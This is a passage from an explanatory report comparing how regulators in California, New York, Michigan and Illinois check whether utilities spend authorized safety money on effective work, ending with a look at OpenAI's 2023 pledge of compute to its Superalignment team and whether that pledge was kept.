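The April text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1774* (2026), would have given the CPUC until June 30, 2027 to complete an audit of all wildfire spending since January 2021, or until the end of that year if it explained the delay. Further audits would have followed, each covering four years. An outside firm would have examined whether the spending was reasonable, went to its authorized purpose and measurably reduced risk, and whether it duplicated other charges. The audit branch does not usually examine whether spending reduced risk.

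The bill also attached consequences to the answers. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1774* (2026), the CPUC would have had to:

- disallow any cost that it judged unreasonable, imprudent or improperly incurred, after considering the audit;
- disallow a cost if the utility had not kept adequate records for the audit;
- explain its reasons in writing if it departed from the auditor's findings.

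If the last rule had applied to Crowe's reports, the CPUC could not have approved the $59.8 million without explaining why it disagreed with Crowe.

Supporters of the bill argued that regulators routinely approved wildfire plans without enough scrutiny, while the cost drove up customers' bills. Wildfire-related costs made up about 27 percent of PG&E's revenue requirement in 2024. PG&E and Southern California Edison replied that existing controls were extensive and that the bill could delay fire prevention, create conflicting oversight and raise costs. Committee staff agreed that the CPUC could already hire outside auditors. The bill would have removed the CPUC's choice about whether and when to do so.

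The utilities had some reason to worry about delay, because the later audits had to come before any proceeding in which a utility sought money for wildfire work. Cost is a weaker objection, because the CPUC expected to need $500,000 to $1 million for staff and perhaps several million dollars for the auditor, while Consumer Watchdog puts the three utilities' wildfire spending at about $9 billion a year.

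Some supporters expected too much of the bill. Joy Chen, who leads a network of fire survivors, told legislators that the 2025 Eaton fire near Los Angeles might never have happened if the bill had been law. She was referring to reports that Edison had collected money to maintain transmission lines but had not spent it. But the bill called for an audit of wildfire spending that utilities had incurred, so an auditor could have approved every dollar Edison spent without looking for work it had skipped.

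The Assembly's utilities committee approved the bill 13–0, but the appropriations committee held it on May 14, 2026, which kept it from a vote of the full Assembly. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill. A 2024 proposal to audit every wildfire and emergency account failed in the Senate's appropriations committee.

While legislators were considering limits on utilities' liability for fires, Consumer Watchdog accused them of protecting the companies. *Wildfire costs loom over California legislative session* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the legislature did not grant that protection and that PG&E's share price fell by 20 percent. The April version of another bill, AB 2700, would have had the CPUC audit wildfire costs and, where they were unreasonable, recommend lower rates. The governor has since signed a bill with that number, but *Calif. governor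 signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims* (FireRescue1, 2026) describes it as ordering a study of how utilities could make up what fire victims did not receive in PG&E's bankruptcy.

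## How do other utilities and states deal with unspent safety money?

In California, customers usually get unspent safety money back only if somebody notices the underspending and persuades the commissioners to act. A regulator can also set the consequences in advance, by ordering a utility to refund whatever it does not spend or by cutting its profit if it replaces fewer miles of pipe than it promised. Such rules are quicker and more predictable than a later audit. But a refund leaves the safety work undone, and a utility that has to return its savings has little reason to look for cheaper ways to do the work.

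### Edison's refund for unspent capital

In 2006, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted a rule of this kind, the reliability investment incentive mechanism, for Southern California Edison. In March 2009 it approved a revised version that Edison had negotiated with a coalition of utility employees (decision D.09-03-025). The mechanism covered capital spending to keep the electric system reliable. Much of that is also safety work, since a worn-out wire can injure someone as well as cause an outage.

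Edison had forecast $2.556 billion of reliability spending for 2009 through 2011, and the settlement would adjust that figure to match the amount the CPUC adopted. If Edison spent less than the adopted total over the three years, it had to refund the difference. If it spent more, it could not recover the excess through this mechanism. Managers could still move money among the reliability categories, which the CPUC thought left them enough freedom.

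The CPUC described the refund as the whole difference in spending, which would be severe if taken literally. Suppose Edison had invested $10 million less than forecast in each of the three years. With the 8 percent return and 3 percent depreciation used earlier, customers would have paid at most $6.6 million toward the missing equipment by the end of 2011, but they would get $30 million back. The CPUC may have meant to refund only what customers had paid toward that equipment, in which case Edison would have lost only its gain from underspending.

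Edison also had to employ a target number of workers or pay a second refund, set at $16,500 for each of the first 30 missing positions and $77,500 for each one after that. A shortage of 50 people would have cost about $2 million. The CPUC reasoned that Edison needed people to carry out the planned investment, and its line crews were already working excessive overtime. A headcount is easy to check, but it doesn't measure what the workers did.

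The Division of Ratepayer Advocates objected that the mechanism did not ensure better reliability. In 2006 the CPUC had likewise worried that it was rewarding Edison for spending money whether or not the spending accomplished anything. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, wanted to drop the headcount target and encourage Edison to spend up to the authorized amounts but not beyond them. In 2009 the CPUC conceded that earmarking the money would not necessarily improve reliability. It approved the mechanism anyway, because it had justified much of Edison's capital spending on reliability grounds and thought Edison should spend the money on reliability.

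In the same decision, the CPUC rejected another refund rule that Edison had proposed. Edison wanted its 2010 and 2011 rates to follow the capital budget its board had approved, and offered to refund anything it did not spend. The CPUC replied that companies do not always carry out their budgets as planned, and that no other party had analyzed these budgets in detail. Even with a refund rule, somebody has to examine the forecast, because a company whose forecast is too high can avoid a refund by spending the full amount.

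### New York refunds the difference whatever the reason

New York applies a refund rule, which regulators call a downward-only reconciliation, to a utility's equipment as a whole. The New York Public Service Commission defended the rule in 2024, when it set one year of rates for Central Hudson Gas & Electric. Those rates assumed certain values for equipment in service and depreciation. If the actual figures are lower, the company owes customers the related revenue, but it gets nothing extra if they are higher.

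In the earlier example of $20 million of unbuilt pipe, New York's rule would return the $2.2 million a year to customers. The company would gain nothing from the delay but would not pay a penalty.

The judges who heard Central Hudson's case had recommended dropping the rule, partly because a forecast for a single year should be fairly reliable. Central Hudson agreed. It traced the rule to a 2007 case about Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), New York City's main electric utility, which had underfunded its construction budgets for ten years. Central Hudson said the commission's staff had not shown that it had a similar history. It also argued that weather and supply problems make spending vary from year to year, which a three-year plan allows for but a one-year plan does not. If the commission insisted on a rule, the company wanted it to cover overspending as well as underspending.

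The commission kept the rule as it was. It noted that it had expanded Con Edison's version in the next case, even though the company had recently overspent in almost every category. In its view, a utility should not keep customers' money that it fails to use, whatever its record. It added that Central Hudson had underspent its total capital budget in 2022, but did not say by how much.

The rule answers the complaint about timing well. If Central Hudson finishes a pipe in January instead of December, it gives up only the revenue for the time the pipe was not yet in service. The rule also avoids an argument about motives, which took up much of the San Bruno investigation. But the commission's claim that the rule "incentivizes the Company to operate more efficiently" is harder to accept, because a company that completes its whole plan for less than the forecast owes customers the same refund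 as one that saved the money by building less.

Because the rule covers total equipment, Central Hudson could skip a safety project, buy something else and owe no refund. The commission accepts this and lets utilities shift capital between projects, then ask again for money for the ones they did not finish. For example, Central Hudson had put off paving work at its own sites since 2021 and asked for about $698,000 for 2024. The staff recommended about $335,000 because they doubted the company would make repairs it had intentionally delayed. The commission approved the larger amount because further deterioration could endanger employees and visitors.

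### Targets for miles of pipe

New York's utility commission also tracks physical work. Central Hudson is to replace 15 miles of leak-prone gas pipe a year. The company asked for $26.4 million for this in 2024 (about $1.8 million a mile), and the commission's staff recommended $23.7 million (about $1.6 million a mile). Both agreed on the mileage, so the commission can check the company's progress whatever the cost per mile.

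A company that misses a mileage target may lose some of its profit. For 2020, Con Edison faced a penalty of 15 basis points over its replacement of gas mains, according to S&P Global (2021). That is 0.15 percentage points of the return on shareholders' money, or $1.5 million for every $1 billion they have invested. Con Edison cited obstacles including the new outdoor dining areas on New York's streets. The commission agreed that the obstacles were beyond the company's control, excused the penalty, and lowered the target for 2020 through 2022 from 270 miles to 247.

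New York City complained that Con Edison would escape a penalty in one part of its safety program while earning rewards in others. The commission agreed to limit the rewards, including one for beating a target on managing leaks. That seems fair, because a company excused from paying for bad luck should not profit from good luck. The case also shows that a penalty written as a formula may still depend on a regulator's judgment.

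A company that is behind on its mileage target has a reason to replace pipe under the streets that are easiest to dig up, even if the most dangerous pipe is elsewhere. Regulators can avoid this by penalizing bad results instead. T&D World's *New York Commission Reviews Performance of the State's Large Public Utilities* reports that for 2020 Con Edison lost $5 million and New York State Electric & Gas lost $7 million because their customers' power failed too often, not counting major storms. Shareholders paid both penalties. This approach lets the company decide how to prevent outages, and it works because outages are frequent enough to count. It is much less useful for gas explosions, because a company can neglect its pipes for years before one fails.

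### Tree trimming in Michigan

Trees cause more power outages in Michigan than anything else, and the state has tried several ways of controlling the money for trimming them. In 2008 its Public Service Commission ordered Consumers Energy, one of the two largest electric utilities, to adjust customers' rates to match what it actually spent on trimming, as Judge Markey recounted in a 2010 appeal. The state's attorney general had argued that this was retroactive ratemaking. The court let the adjustment stand because it was prospective, according to the summary in Midpage's *In re Consumers Energy Co* (2010). The New York commission also concluded that its refund rule was not retroactive. Setting the rule first therefore has an important legal advantage. In California, legislative staff warned that refunds ordered after an audit might violate the ban on retroactive ratemaking.

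Michigan's second approach was to earmark a specific sum. After storms in the summer of 2021, the other large utility, DTE Electric, offered $70 million from its profits for extra tree trimming through 2023. This was in addition to the $283 million that the Michigan Public Service Commission had authorized for 2019 through 2021. DTE had to credit customers' bills with any of the $70 million it did not spend on trimming.

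In September 2024, however, an audit found that DTE and Consumers Energy were both behind on their intended trimming cycles, Utility Dive reported. DTE could have spent all the money and still fallen behind, if trimming cost more than expected or the backlog was too large. In that case, a refund rule would have had no effect.

The Liberty Consulting Group carried out the audit for the state. It checked the utilities' equipment against their records, which an audit of invoices would not do, and reviewed staffing, maintenance and storm response. Liberty made 42 recommendations for DTE and 33 for Consumers (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2024). It found that DTE had a very large backlog of ground-level transformer inspections and told the company to complete its manhole inspections on schedule.

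Both companies had to answer every recommendation within about two months. If the commission had highlighted a recommendation as an urgent safety matter, they had to say whether they agreed there was a problem, then either give a timeline for Liberty's solution or propose a different solution. California's regulators, by contrast, let PG&E avoid giving even an estimated date for replacing its old wire. But the Michigan reports came almost two years after the audit was ordered. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Recommends Accountability for Utilities and Affordability for Customers* (2024) adds that the audit did not directly address why the systems had failed in the past, and that the utilities faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

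Michigan's newer refund rule applies to capital spending. In March 2026 the commission set aside $226 million for three Consumers Energy programs to improve local lines. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Commission approves additional investments to advance Consumers Energy's significant reliability improvements* (2026), the company must prove in a later case that it spent the money on approved projects, and it may have to refund the rest. Managers have less freedom under this rule than under the New York or Edison rules, because they cannot satisfy it by buying other equipment. Refunds are also less automatic, because the commission must decide on them in another case. DTE has a similar arrangement for $348 million in 2026 and $282.5 million in 2027.

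The same March 2026 decision gave Consumers $186 million for clearing trees. The commission announced no similar refund condition for this money, so the check on this work is the trimming cycle, the time it takes to clear the whole low-voltage network. At the pace Consumers has been working, that would take 10.2 years. It aims to reach five years by 2030–31, which will require trimming about twice as many miles a year.

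A trimming cycle is harder to game than a yearly mileage target because the company must eventually reach every line, including the difficult ones, though it can still leave those until last. The commission has told DTE to record tree-related outages on circuits that fall behind schedule and to present the data in its next rate case, according to T&D World's *Michigan PUC Approves Additional $242.4 Million for DTE Electric Investments*. The data should show whether the delayed circuits are the ones where trimming matters most.

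### Chicago's pipes and the limits of later review

In Illinois, regulators and consumer groups accused Peoples Gas, which supplies Chicago, of wasting money on replacing old iron mains, not of failing to spend it. A 2013 law let the company charge customers for new pipe through a monthly surcharge, without waiting for a rate case, according to PIRG's *Update on Troubled Peoples Gas Pipe Replacement Program*. PIRG is a consumer campaign group that has long criticized the program.

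A surcharge of this kind gives a company no reason to skip work, because the company collects money as it builds. But the surcharge also weakens the pressure to keep costs down. Capitol News Illinois puts the first budget estimate for the program at $1.4 billion. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers, later calculated that continuing it would cost $12.8 billion, though Peoples Gas said the true figure was lower. According to PIRG (2022), the faster pace of work "overwhelmed the management" at Peoples Gas and led the Illinois Commerce Commission to order an audit, also by Liberty.

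The Illinois Commerce Commission (2025) restated that, under state law, a utility can recover costs only if it shows that they were just, reasonable and prudently incurred. Customers are therefore supposed to get refunds if a later review finds waste. The state's attorney general alleged that Peoples Gas had used its surcharges from 2017 through 2023 to charge customers for ineligible work, expired permits and contract changes that it could not substantiate. The two sides settled in April 2026, more than nine years after the first of those charges.

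The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Settlements with Peoples Gas, North Shore Gas* (2026) describes the terms, which needed the commission's approval. Customers would receive $75 million in credits over three years for the pipe surcharge. The total of $125 million also includes $50 million for a separate dispute about unpaid bills. Peoples Gas would also remove $130 million of capital from its rates. The attorney general estimated that this would save customers more than $350 million over time, because they would otherwise pay a return on the capital as well as the capital itself. Because the case settled, the public does not know how much of the spending was wasteful.

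The settlement also sets rules for future spending. Peoples Gas must seek competitive bids for contracts above $25,000, document and approve cost changes above $5,000, and report on each project when it is finished. These rules may do more good than the credits, because reviewers will have records made at the time instead of having to reconstruct the costs years later.

The commission had changed the program itself in February 2025, setting a 2035 deadline for removing the high-risk iron pipe and creating a safety monitor to watch the work, according to Lincoln Daily News' *ICC orders more oversight of Illinois utility’s pipe replacement project*. Peoples Gas said this meant replacing more than 1,000 miles of pipe. As with a trimming cycle, a deadline for all the high-risk pipe gives the company less room to substitute easy jobs than a mileage target it can meet with any pipe it chooses.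 The monitor can also check the order in which the company works.

### Which design works best?

The differences are easiest to see with one invented utility. Suppose its rates assume $100 million of expense to trim 10,000 miles of line. It might do all the work cheaply, skip some of it, or spend the full amount and still not finish:

| Rule | 10,000 miles for $80 million | 8,000 miles for $80 million | 8,000 miles for $100 million |
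|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rates | Company keeps $20 million | Company keeps $20 million | No gain or loss |
| Refund of unspent money | Customers get $20 million | Customers get $20 million | No gain or loss |
| Mileage target with a penalty | Company keeps $20 million | Company keeps $20 million and pays the penalty | Company pays the penalty |
| Refund and mileage target together | Customers get $20 million | Customers get $20 million and company pays the penalty | Company pays the penalty |
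| Surcharge for actual costs, with a later review | Customers pay $80 million | Customers pay $80 million | Customers pay $100 million, minus any waste the reviewer finds |

A mileage target separates the efficient company from the one that skipped a fifth of the work, but it deters skipping only if the penalty exceeds the savings. If skipping 2,000 miles saves $20 million and the penalty is $5 million, the company is still $15 million better off. If the company must also refund unspent money, it gains nothing by skipping work, so even a small penalty leaves it worse off. The combination therefore protects best against neglected work, but it doesn't reward the efficient company unless the regulator lets it keep part of the savings once it has met the target.

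Refund rules can also encourage a company to use up its budget. A utility that finishes its tree trimming for $80 million of a $100 million budget loses nothing by spending the remaining $20 million, whether or not the extra work is useful. The incentive is stronger for capital spending, because the utility earns a return on extra equipment.

The way regulators forecast costs can add to this. In the Central Hudson case, the company asked for $3.3 million in 2024 for the stations that control gas pressure. The New York commission's staff recommended $2.13 million, based on average spending over the previous three years, and noted that the company had spent less than its budget in three of the past five. The commission accepted the averaging method but adjusted for inflation and added projects not reflected in the average, bringing the amount to $3.18 million. Basing budgets on past spending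 keeps a utility from collecting repeatedly for work it never does. But a utility that finds a cheaper way to maintain its stations can expect a smaller budget next time, and under a refund rule it also has to give back this year's savings.

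## Does spending the authorized amount make the system safer?

Refund rules and mileage targets push a utility to do the work its rates were set to cover, but that work makes customers safer only if it reduces danger. In 2021 PG&E spent more than twice the authorized amount on a program to clear extra trees from its power lines, and it beat its mileage target. A year later, PG&E's own analysis found no statistically significant drop in fires, outages or tree failures as a result, according to *Prepared Testimony of Eric Borden* (2023). Borden is a consultant who testified for The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group.

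A utility can also spend less than authorized and leave its customers just as safe, or safer.

### When underspending does no harm

Sometimes a utility spends less than authorized because the work costs less than expected. In 2024 PG&E had approval to spend $1,528 million on connecting new customers and spent $1,306 million. It still completed more than 13,000 jobs, 30 percent more than in 2023, according to the *Report to California Legislature Regarding Filsinger Energy Partners* (2025) from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. PG&E credited lower costs per job, but it also said that the approval had come too late in the year for it to spend everything. Connecting customers isn't safety work, but as with PG&E's electric mapping, the $222 million difference alone doesn't show how much PG&E saved and how much work it delayed.

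Money can also move to something more urgent, as when PG&E began replacing leaking gas service lines instead of mains. A larger change came with fast-trip settings. These make a power line's protective equipment more sensitive, so it cuts power quickly when a branch touches the wire. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) reports that PG&E tried the settings on about half of its lines in high-threat fire districts in 2021 and extended them to the rest in 2022. The company then decided to move away from extra tree clearing. PG&E had prepared the forecast behind its 2022 rates before it used the settings, so anyone comparing its spending with that forecast could mistake a cut in tree work for neglect, even if the settings prevented more fires than the tree work did.

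### Did PG&E clear trees on its most dangerous lines?

California law requires utilities to keep trees at least four feet from local power lines in areas of high fire risk. PG&E cleared twelve feet under its enhanced program and set a target of 2,455 miles for 2019.

PG&E was then on criminal probation for safety violations related to the San Bruno explosion, and a court-appointed monitor, the lawyer Mark Filip, was checking its work. On October 16, 2020, he wrote to the judge, William Alsup, that PG&E had pursued the mileage target without following its own risk model. That model gave 100 circuits (separate networks of local power lines) much higher risk scores than the other 596. Courthouse News reported that about 59 percent of the 2019 work was on the lower-risk circuits.

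PG&E had favored the dangerous circuits somewhat, since they received 41 percent of the work but made up only 14 percent of the list. It could probably have done much more of the work on those circuits. Warner and colleagues' figures for PG&E's system imply an average of about 33 high-threat miles per circuit, so 100 circuits would have had room for the whole target.

Filip also found that 92 percent of the miles PG&E counted through November 2019 needed no tree trimming, so crews could finish them quickly. In 2020 the share fell to 57 percent, by a preliminary count. His team also looked for dangerous trees that PG&E's inspectors had missed, and found 11.4 per mile in mid-2019, 1.1 late that year after PG&E improved its training, and 4.8 in 2020.

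The monitor found a similar problem with transmission towers. PG&E planned for workers to climb and inspect 967 structures in high-threat areas by the end of August 2020, before the peak of the fire season. By then it had inspected none of them, but had climbed 1,000 towers outside those areas.

PG&E denied that it had deliberately chosen low-risk miles. Courthouse News' *PG&E Denies Prioritizing Cleanup in Low Fire-Risk Areas* reports that the company told the court it had never meant to schedule work by risk score alone, and that it also had to consider weather, permits, the supply of local workers, residents' wishes and other work on the same lines. It said its contractors had trimmed or removed more than 180,000 trees in 2019 for $400 million, 94,000 of them in the highest-risk areas. The scheduling constraints reasonably explain some departures from the ranking, but not why so many of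 the miles needed no trimming. PG&E accepted that it had to give more weight to the riskiest areas, and it blamed the tower inspections on a lack of specific guidance to the team responsible.

### The regulator's reply

The CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, responded in November by telling PG&E's interim chief executive that CPUC staff had found more defects in the company's tree work than in other utilities' (Batjer, 2020). She said she had ordered staff to gather facts and determine whether PG&E belonged in a six-step process of stricter oversight, which the CPUC had created as a condition of the company's exit from bankruptcy.

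The CPUC's Wildfire Safety Division had already been asking PG&E how it used risk models to choose its work. In December 2020, the division rejected PG&E's answer as insufficient in its *WSD Evaluation of PG&E's RCP*. Its audit of the tree program followed in February 2021.

The CPUC Wildfire Safety Division's *Audit Report on PG&E’s Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program* (2021) confirmed that PG&E completed 1,878 miles of enhanced vegetation work in 2020, exceeding its target of 1,800. But only 3.2 percent of those miles were on the 20 riskiest circuits by one of PG&E's rankings, and 4.9 percent by another. PG&E did no enhanced work on four of the top 20 circuits in the first ranking, or on nine in the second.

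PG&E had given the staff three conflicting rankings of its circuits in five months. The Woodacre 1101 circuit was second in the September 2020 list and 180th in the January 2021 list. PG&E explained that its only wildfire model dated from 2018, and that for tree work it had averaged the wildfire score with scores for capacity, reliability, power shutoffs and safety, weighting all five equally. But a score of 100 seemed to mean the lowest risk on the safety scale, while it meant the highest on the others, so the average could push a dangerous circuit down the list. The staff doubted that managers were using any of the rankings. PG&E had told them that each region received a mileage target for the year, which suggested that managers were planning by miles.

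In its own compliance report the following month, PG&E (2021) claimed that it had achieved the planned risk reduction by completing nearly all of its 2020 commitments. Completing that work doesn't show that risk fell as planned if many of the miles were in the wrong places.

In April 2021, the CPUC put PG&E in the first step of the oversight process and required a plan to correct the problem and a progress report every 90 days. Later that year, the CPUC wrote that this step had shifted tree work toward the riskiest areas as intended, but it kept PG&E in the process because the company still had to meet its 2021 target.

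### Where PG&E worked in 2021

For 2021, PG&E promised to do at least 80 percent of its enhanced tree work on the top 20 percent of its risk-ranked miles. It later reported doing 98 percent there. Borden calculated that only 31 percent of the work was in the top 20 percent of risk.

Both percentages can be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a utility has ten stretches of line. One has 40 percent of the total fire risk, the next has 20 percent, and the other eight have 5 percent each. The first two are the top 20 percent of stretches by risk. If the utility clears only the second, it can truthfully report that all its work was in the top 20 percent, although it has not touched the most dangerous stretch.

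PG&E had divided its high-threat lines into 3,233 segments and counted the highest-ranked 647 as the top 20 percent. Using PG&E's own risk scores, Borden found that just 30 segments held 20 percent of the risk. His table shows where the company worked:

| Share of total risk, riskiest lines first | Miles of line | Miles cleared in 2021 | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 849 | 605 | 31% |
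| 20–30% | 615 | 450 | 23% |
| 30–40% | 793 | 548 | 28% |
| 40–50% | 956 | 262 | 13% |
| Remaining 50% | 22,396 | 118 | 6% |

PG&E's claim was misleading, but the contrast between 98 and 31 percent makes its performance look worse than it was. The riskiest group had only 849 miles, and PG&E cleared 1,983 miles in total. After subtracting miles cleared in earlier years, Borden found that PG&E could have done at most 41 percent of its work in that group. The table also shows that PG&E did 94 percent of the work on the eighth of the system that held half the risk, a large improvement on 2020. The roughly 380 miles it cleared outside the first 40 percent of risk cost about $148 million at its average cost per mile.

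The mileage target also appears to have raised the cost. PG&E's managers had budgeted $536 million and still forecast that amount in November, but the program cost $770 million for the year. The cost per tree, calculated from Borden's quarterly figures, rose from about $1,730 in the first nine months to about $2,890 in the last three. Late bills may account for part of the increase. But PG&E acknowledged that it had needed more crews to reach the target and had paid many contractors by the hour, at prices they would accept. PG&E also counted completed miles in a long-term bonus plan for managers.

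PG&E attributed the overspending to higher wages under a new state law, 59,000 more trees than forecast, removing more trees instead of trimming them, and the cost of dealing with the cut wood. Borden answered that none of this showed a benefit to customers and asked the CPUC to deny PG&E the whole $350 million under review. He objected in particular to October 2021 instructions for crews to remove trees within 12 feet of a line even if an inspector had marked them only for pruning. PG&E called the instructions a clarification of its existing procedures.

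### How much risk does a dollar remove?

To compare tree work with other ways of preventing fires, a regulator needs an estimate of the risk each one removes for its cost. California utilities have calculated this as risk-spend efficiency:

risk-spend efficiency = (risk before the work − risk after the work) ÷ cost

The CPUC now also uses a similar measure, the cost-benefit ratio. The CPUC explains that a project with a ratio of 2.0 removes twice as much risk per dollar as one with a ratio of 1.0.

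PG&E filed estimates for its wildfire programs in June 2021, while the year's tree clearing was under way. Borden's chart includes these:

| Program | Risk-spend efficiency |
|---|---|
| Routine tree trimming | 3,501 |
| Testing wooden poles | 343 |
| Strengthening overhead lines | 5.6 |
| Burying lines | 4.5 |
| Enhanced tree work | 2.5 |

By PG&E's estimate, enhanced tree work was among its least efficient programs. Pole testing removed more than 100 times as much risk per dollar, yet in 2023 the company did not complete 55 percent of its authorized pole tests.

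The estimates are rough, and PG&E later revised them. The huge figure for routine trimming probably comes from comparing it with no trimming at all, which would make it a poor guide to the value of trimming somewhat more. Smaller activities may also have no estimates. In an earlier filing, PG&E said it could not calculate efficiency for each wildfire initiative because it did not organize its programs and costs that way.

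#### Evidence from fires that did not start

Warner and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the programs against fire records. They trained a statistical model on fires that PG&E's lines started from 2015 through 2019 to predict the fire danger on each circuit each day from weather, vegetation and terrain. They then compared circuits that PG&E had cleared along at least half their length with circuits that had almost the same predicted danger but little or no enhanced clearing. They could make this comparison because PG&E had not consistently cleared its riskiest circuits first, a failure the monitor had complained about.

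They could not do the same for fast-trip settings, which PG&E had turned on everywhere by 2022. Instead, they compared dangerous days before and after the change. They had too few buried lines to study, so they assumed that a tree cannot start a fire on one. Their results, from the best value to the worst, were:

| Measure | Fewer fires started by trees hitting lines | Cost used in the study |
|---|---|---|
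| Fast-trip settings | 82% (range 67–90%) | $150 million a year, plus the cost of outages |
| Burying lines | 100% (assumed) | $3 million per mile |
| Enhanced tree work | 48% (range 3–73%) | $250,000 per mile |

The researchers compared burying power lines with clearing the trees around them by the cost of saving one building from fire. Burying a mile of line costs twelve times as much as clearing it. Because trees grow back, the researchers assumed that the benefit of clearing fades to nothing over ten years, while a buried line lasts forty. On those assumptions, burying prevents roughly seventeen times as many fires over its life as a single round of clearing, before any adjustment for financing or future climate. Clearing would compare even less favorably with burying at PG&E's actual 2021 clearing cost of about $389,000 per mile.

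The evidence that enhanced clearing prevents any fires is fairly weak. The range in the table almost reaches zero, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched each cleared circuit with one similar circuit instead of two. PG&E's own finding of no significant effect is therefore compatible with theirs. The evidence for fast-trip settings is much stronger, although it comes from comparing different years.

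The value of one measure also depends on what else the utility is doing. Suppose a stretch of line would start ten fires, and burying it would prevent all ten. If fast-trip settings already prevent 82 percent of them, burying the line prevents only 1.8 more for the same price. Warner and colleagues estimate that, after counting other savings such as fewer outages, the settings made burying lines about four times as expensive per building saved. A forecast that was sensible when the CPUC approved it can become poor value within a few years, even if the utility follows it exactly.

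Fast-trip settings have drawbacks that a comparison of utility spending leaves out. They caused six to seven million customer-hours of outages a year, which the study counted as a cost, and they leave about 18 percent of the risk in place. For fire damage, the study counted only burned buildings, so it left out the lives that burying a line might save.

Newer work has similar findings. In Warner's later study, *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas*, the highest benefit-cost ratio, 3.3, came from combining operating measures with equipment that detects trouble on a line, without rebuilding or burying lines. The study's scenarios are meant to be illustrative. In February 2026, Ava Community Energy concluded that most of PG&E's approved wildfire money was for tree work and burying lines, and that this might not match their value.

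The order of the work also matters when utilities bury lines. Synapse Energy Economics' *PG&E’s Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk* reports that, of 192 miles PG&E buried using a newer risk model, only 35 percent were in the riskiest tenth of the system. Synapse is Borden's firm. The comparison doesn't show whether permits or terrain ruled out some of the riskier miles. For future large plans to bury lines, CPUC's *Resolution SPD-37* makes cost approval conditional and provides for an audit afterward.

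### Counting fires and visiting the work

Regulators can also measure results directly. The CPUC's 2019 decision on yearly spending reports adopted safety performance metrics, such as counts of fires and fallen wires. Small fires, like the power outages that New York penalizes, happen often enough to count. In the years Warner and colleagues studied, a circuit in a high-threat district started a fire about once every three years, and fewer than 5 percent of those fires grew beyond ten acres.

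Weather affects the number of fires, which makes it hard to tell whether spending reduced them. PG&E recorded 14 fires in its high-risk areas from January through May 2025, 44 percent below the average for the previous three years, but rain could explain a few good months. Borden adjusted for weather by dividing the number of fires by the miles of line under fire-weather warnings and the days those warnings lasted. By that measure, fires caused by trees rose 47 percent from 2018 to 2021. But he did not compare cleared lines with similar uncleared ones, so clearing could have helped even though this measure rose.

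Someone also has to check that the listed work was done. Since May 2020, a consulting firm, Filsinger Energy Partners, has acted as the state's operational observer at PG&E. Its September 2025 report covers the seven months from November 2024, when its staff attended hundreds of meetings, including regular ones with senior leaders, and made 18 site visits. All the visits took place in November and February because PG&E had asked for quarterly instead of monthly visits.

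The observer reported that PG&E met all its tree-work targets for 2024, but that the company's internal auditors could not verify from its records that crews had completed the work. The auditors had the same problem in 2023, and PG&E planned to fix it with new tracking technology. The observer also noted that PG&E had only just begun to align its wildfire commitments with the money in its rate case. In earlier years the two had not matched, which left gaps in the budget for required work.

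Those findings are useful, but Cal OES mostly describes PG&E's programs and takes its fire counts from the company. The court's monitor provided stronger evidence because his team walked the lines and counted the trees inspectors had missed.

### What a spending check needs beside it

A match between authorized and actual spending is not evidence of safety. Comparing the two amounts can, by itself, protect customers from some overcharges and help a regulator see where to ask questions.

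Counts of completed work help explain a gap between authorized and actual spending. To judge whether the utility did the right work, a regulator also needs a risk ranking that the utility commits to before the year begins, so that it cannot choose a favorable one later. The utility should then report how much of the total risk it removed, because the share of work in a "top 20 percent" depends on how the utility defines that group. Where possible, the regulator should compare power lines that received the work with similar lines that did not.

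None of this replaces field inspection. In October 2020, one of the monitor's inspectors found a tree with leaves singed by a power line. PG&E was supposed to remove the tree in mid-August and had twice failed to. The company removed it within a day of the monitor's report.

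## What would it take to check an AI developer's safety spending in the same way?

No regulator authorizes an AI developer's safety spending, so a check has to start from what the company itself promised. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made the best-known promise on July 5, 2023, when it formed a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. Compute is computing power, which at these companies comes mostly from specialized chips. Safety researchers need it for experiments and compete for it with the teams that build and sell products.

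Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to the promised amount. OpenAI set the team's share in a budget revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused requests for extra chips between revisions. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

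In an April 2026 New Yorker article, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest and worst chips. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for profitable work, but the company disputes this.

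### Did OpenAI break the promise?

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research (US Senate, 2024). OpenAI answered that it planned to, so under the senators' wording it did not have to give the actual percentage. According to NDTV (2024), its chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the pledge for one team alone.

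The 2023 wording supports part of this reply. OpenAI pledged the compute to a problem and expected many teams to contribute, so one team's share does not show whether the company kept its pledge. But the announcement also said the new team's work would add to existing efforts to make current products safe. If those efforts count toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing.

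OpenAI's statements also differed on what the 20% was a percentage of. Altman's post left out the words "secured to date." Another OpenAI text, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, also leaves them out and gives the commitment as "20% of our compute."

On a strict reading, OpenAI's promise is not due until July 2027. OpenAI could still meet it, or may already have met it by counting other teams, but outsiders don't have the figures to tell.

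### One pledge, several amounts

In a hypothetical case, a developer holds 100 units of compute when it pledges 20 percent to safety, and 1,000 units four years later. In the fourth year it uses 30 units for safety.

| Base for the 20 percent | Amount pledged | Result |
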